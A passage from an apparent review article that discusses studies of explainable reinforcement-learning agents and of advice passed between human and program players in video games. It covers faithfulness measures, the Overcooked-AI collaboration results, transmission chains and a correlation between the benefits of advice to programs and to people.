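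The sentences come from models outside the agent's own network, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked their faithfulness. The models' combined estimates predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, or 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. The map of values came directly from the agent, so it was more faithful in that respect, but people rated it significantly lower for completeness, satisfaction and understandability. A researcher who relied on those ratings alone would favour the less direct explanation. In this case, people also predicted better with the sentences, at least compared with having no explanation.

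### Explanations while playing together

An explanation can also arrive in the middle of a task, when a person has little attention to spare. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tests such explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent chooses a sub-task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanation tells the person which sub-task was chosen. In a pilot, announcing every choice overwhelmed people, so the final version limited announcements to certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way.

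The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions. Fourteen had no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. Teams without explanations averaged 125.0 points and teams with explanations averaged 114.2, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with audio, 8.0 with text and 5.4 without explanations, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.236).

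Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster even if they don't raise the final score. But if all the groups ended at about the same level, those with steeper curves must have started lower. The announcements may have distracted people at first, and part of the "faster learning" would then be recovery from that distraction. Taylor and Stone's advice to report several measures also applies here, because the average score and the learning rate support opposite conclusions.

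The study was far too small to decide between these accounts. Average scores differed by about half a standard deviation, and reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 60 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for learning curves. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have worked out what their partner was doing without being told. Several people in the text group reported not noticing the explanations until later sessions, a problem that doesn't arise when a machine receives the list.

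### Written advice for the next player

In the closest human equivalent of a speed-up experiment, one player writes advice and another reads it before playing. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game and no instructions beyond which keys to use. After each game, they edited the message they had received and passed it on. Their bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

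The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. With each step along the chain, players completed about 1.5 more levels and needed about four fewer key presses to finish a level. The eighth player therefore completed roughly ten more levels than the first. The messages were the only connection between players, so these gains almost certainly came from the advice.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, after about the same total number of lives. Whether the advice reduced the experience needed therefore depends on whether earlier players' lives are counted, as with the senders' training in 2022. The last player in a chain benefited from up to 14 lives that other people had used. The comparison slightly understates the chains'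 performance, because each new player had to start from the first level, while lone players resumed at the last level they had reached.

Most sentences in the messages described either how the game worked or what to do, in roughly equal numbers. The next player tended to get further after receiving either kind, while general strategies such as "avoid trapping yourself" helped somewhat less. Statements of ignorance and length in itself had no clear benefit. A list of key decisions covers only what to do. If these results carry over to the board, a list for human readers should also mention the wall and what happens to anyone who steps into it.

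In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave people and programs the same kind of test. Their final sample was 120 people, who each played five games from a set of ten. A third got no advice, a third read a message from an earlier human player, and a third read one from a program. Colas and colleagues then gave the same messages to copies of the program.

The program learns by keeping 20 candidate sets of rules for the game and revising them as evidence comes in:

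P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a possible set of rules, E is what the program has experienced and L is the advice. P(T) is higher for simpler rules. P(E | T) is how well the rules predict what happened, which the program estimates by running the game under those rules. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the rules would write that message, which a language model, Llama 3.1, estimates. "Avoid yellow" therefore raises the probability of every set of rules in which yellow kills the player, but later experience can still outweigh the advice. Blakeman and Mareschal's receivers, by contrast, have to follow an entry however badly it works.

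Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Warnings worked especially well. In four of the games, players who received them died 37% to 67% less often. A language model that played the games directly, without the rule-learning system, did not benefit significantly from advice, but it was Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that current ones far surpass.

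About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a program each read a false warning about harmless green blocks, and both avoided the blocks for the first three episodes. Other players touched them about five times in that period. In chains of programs, correct advice could also do harm. One game had two workable strategies, and a message that described only one sometimes made later programs do worse by steering them away from the other.

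Colas and colleagues found that the program learned significantly more from messages written by programs than from those written by people. Human readers also did slightly better with the program's messages, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.26). People's messages included analogies ("orange is like terminator"), encouragement and tips on how to approach the game, which human readers could use and the program mostly couldn't. When the program wrote advice based on what human players had experienced, other copies still learned more from it than from the players' own messages, so the problem was how people wrote rather than what they knew.

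In games that required fast reactions, advice helped people little because they still had to practise the movements. Programs benefited from other programs' advice in every game. A test on programs would therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps people with a task that depends on physical skill.

Colas and colleagues also directly measured how well a message's benefit to the program predicts its benefit to people. The two gains were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.17 for overall learning and 0.24 for the number of lives needed to finish the first level. At 0.17, the program's gain accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's gains, so it would be nearly useless for choosing which of two messages to give someone.

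Some of this weakness must come from noise. Each message went to one person, whose result also depended on skill and luck. If the reliability of a gain is the share of its variation that really comes from the message, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for people × reliability for programs)

Suppose the reliability is 0.2 for people and 0.8 for programs. The square root of their product is 0.4, so an observed correlation of 0.17 would imply a true correlation of about 0.43. Giving each message to ten people and averaging their gains would raise the reliability for people to 0.71. If the observed correlation then stayed near 0.17, researchers would have good reason not to use programs to choose explanations for people.
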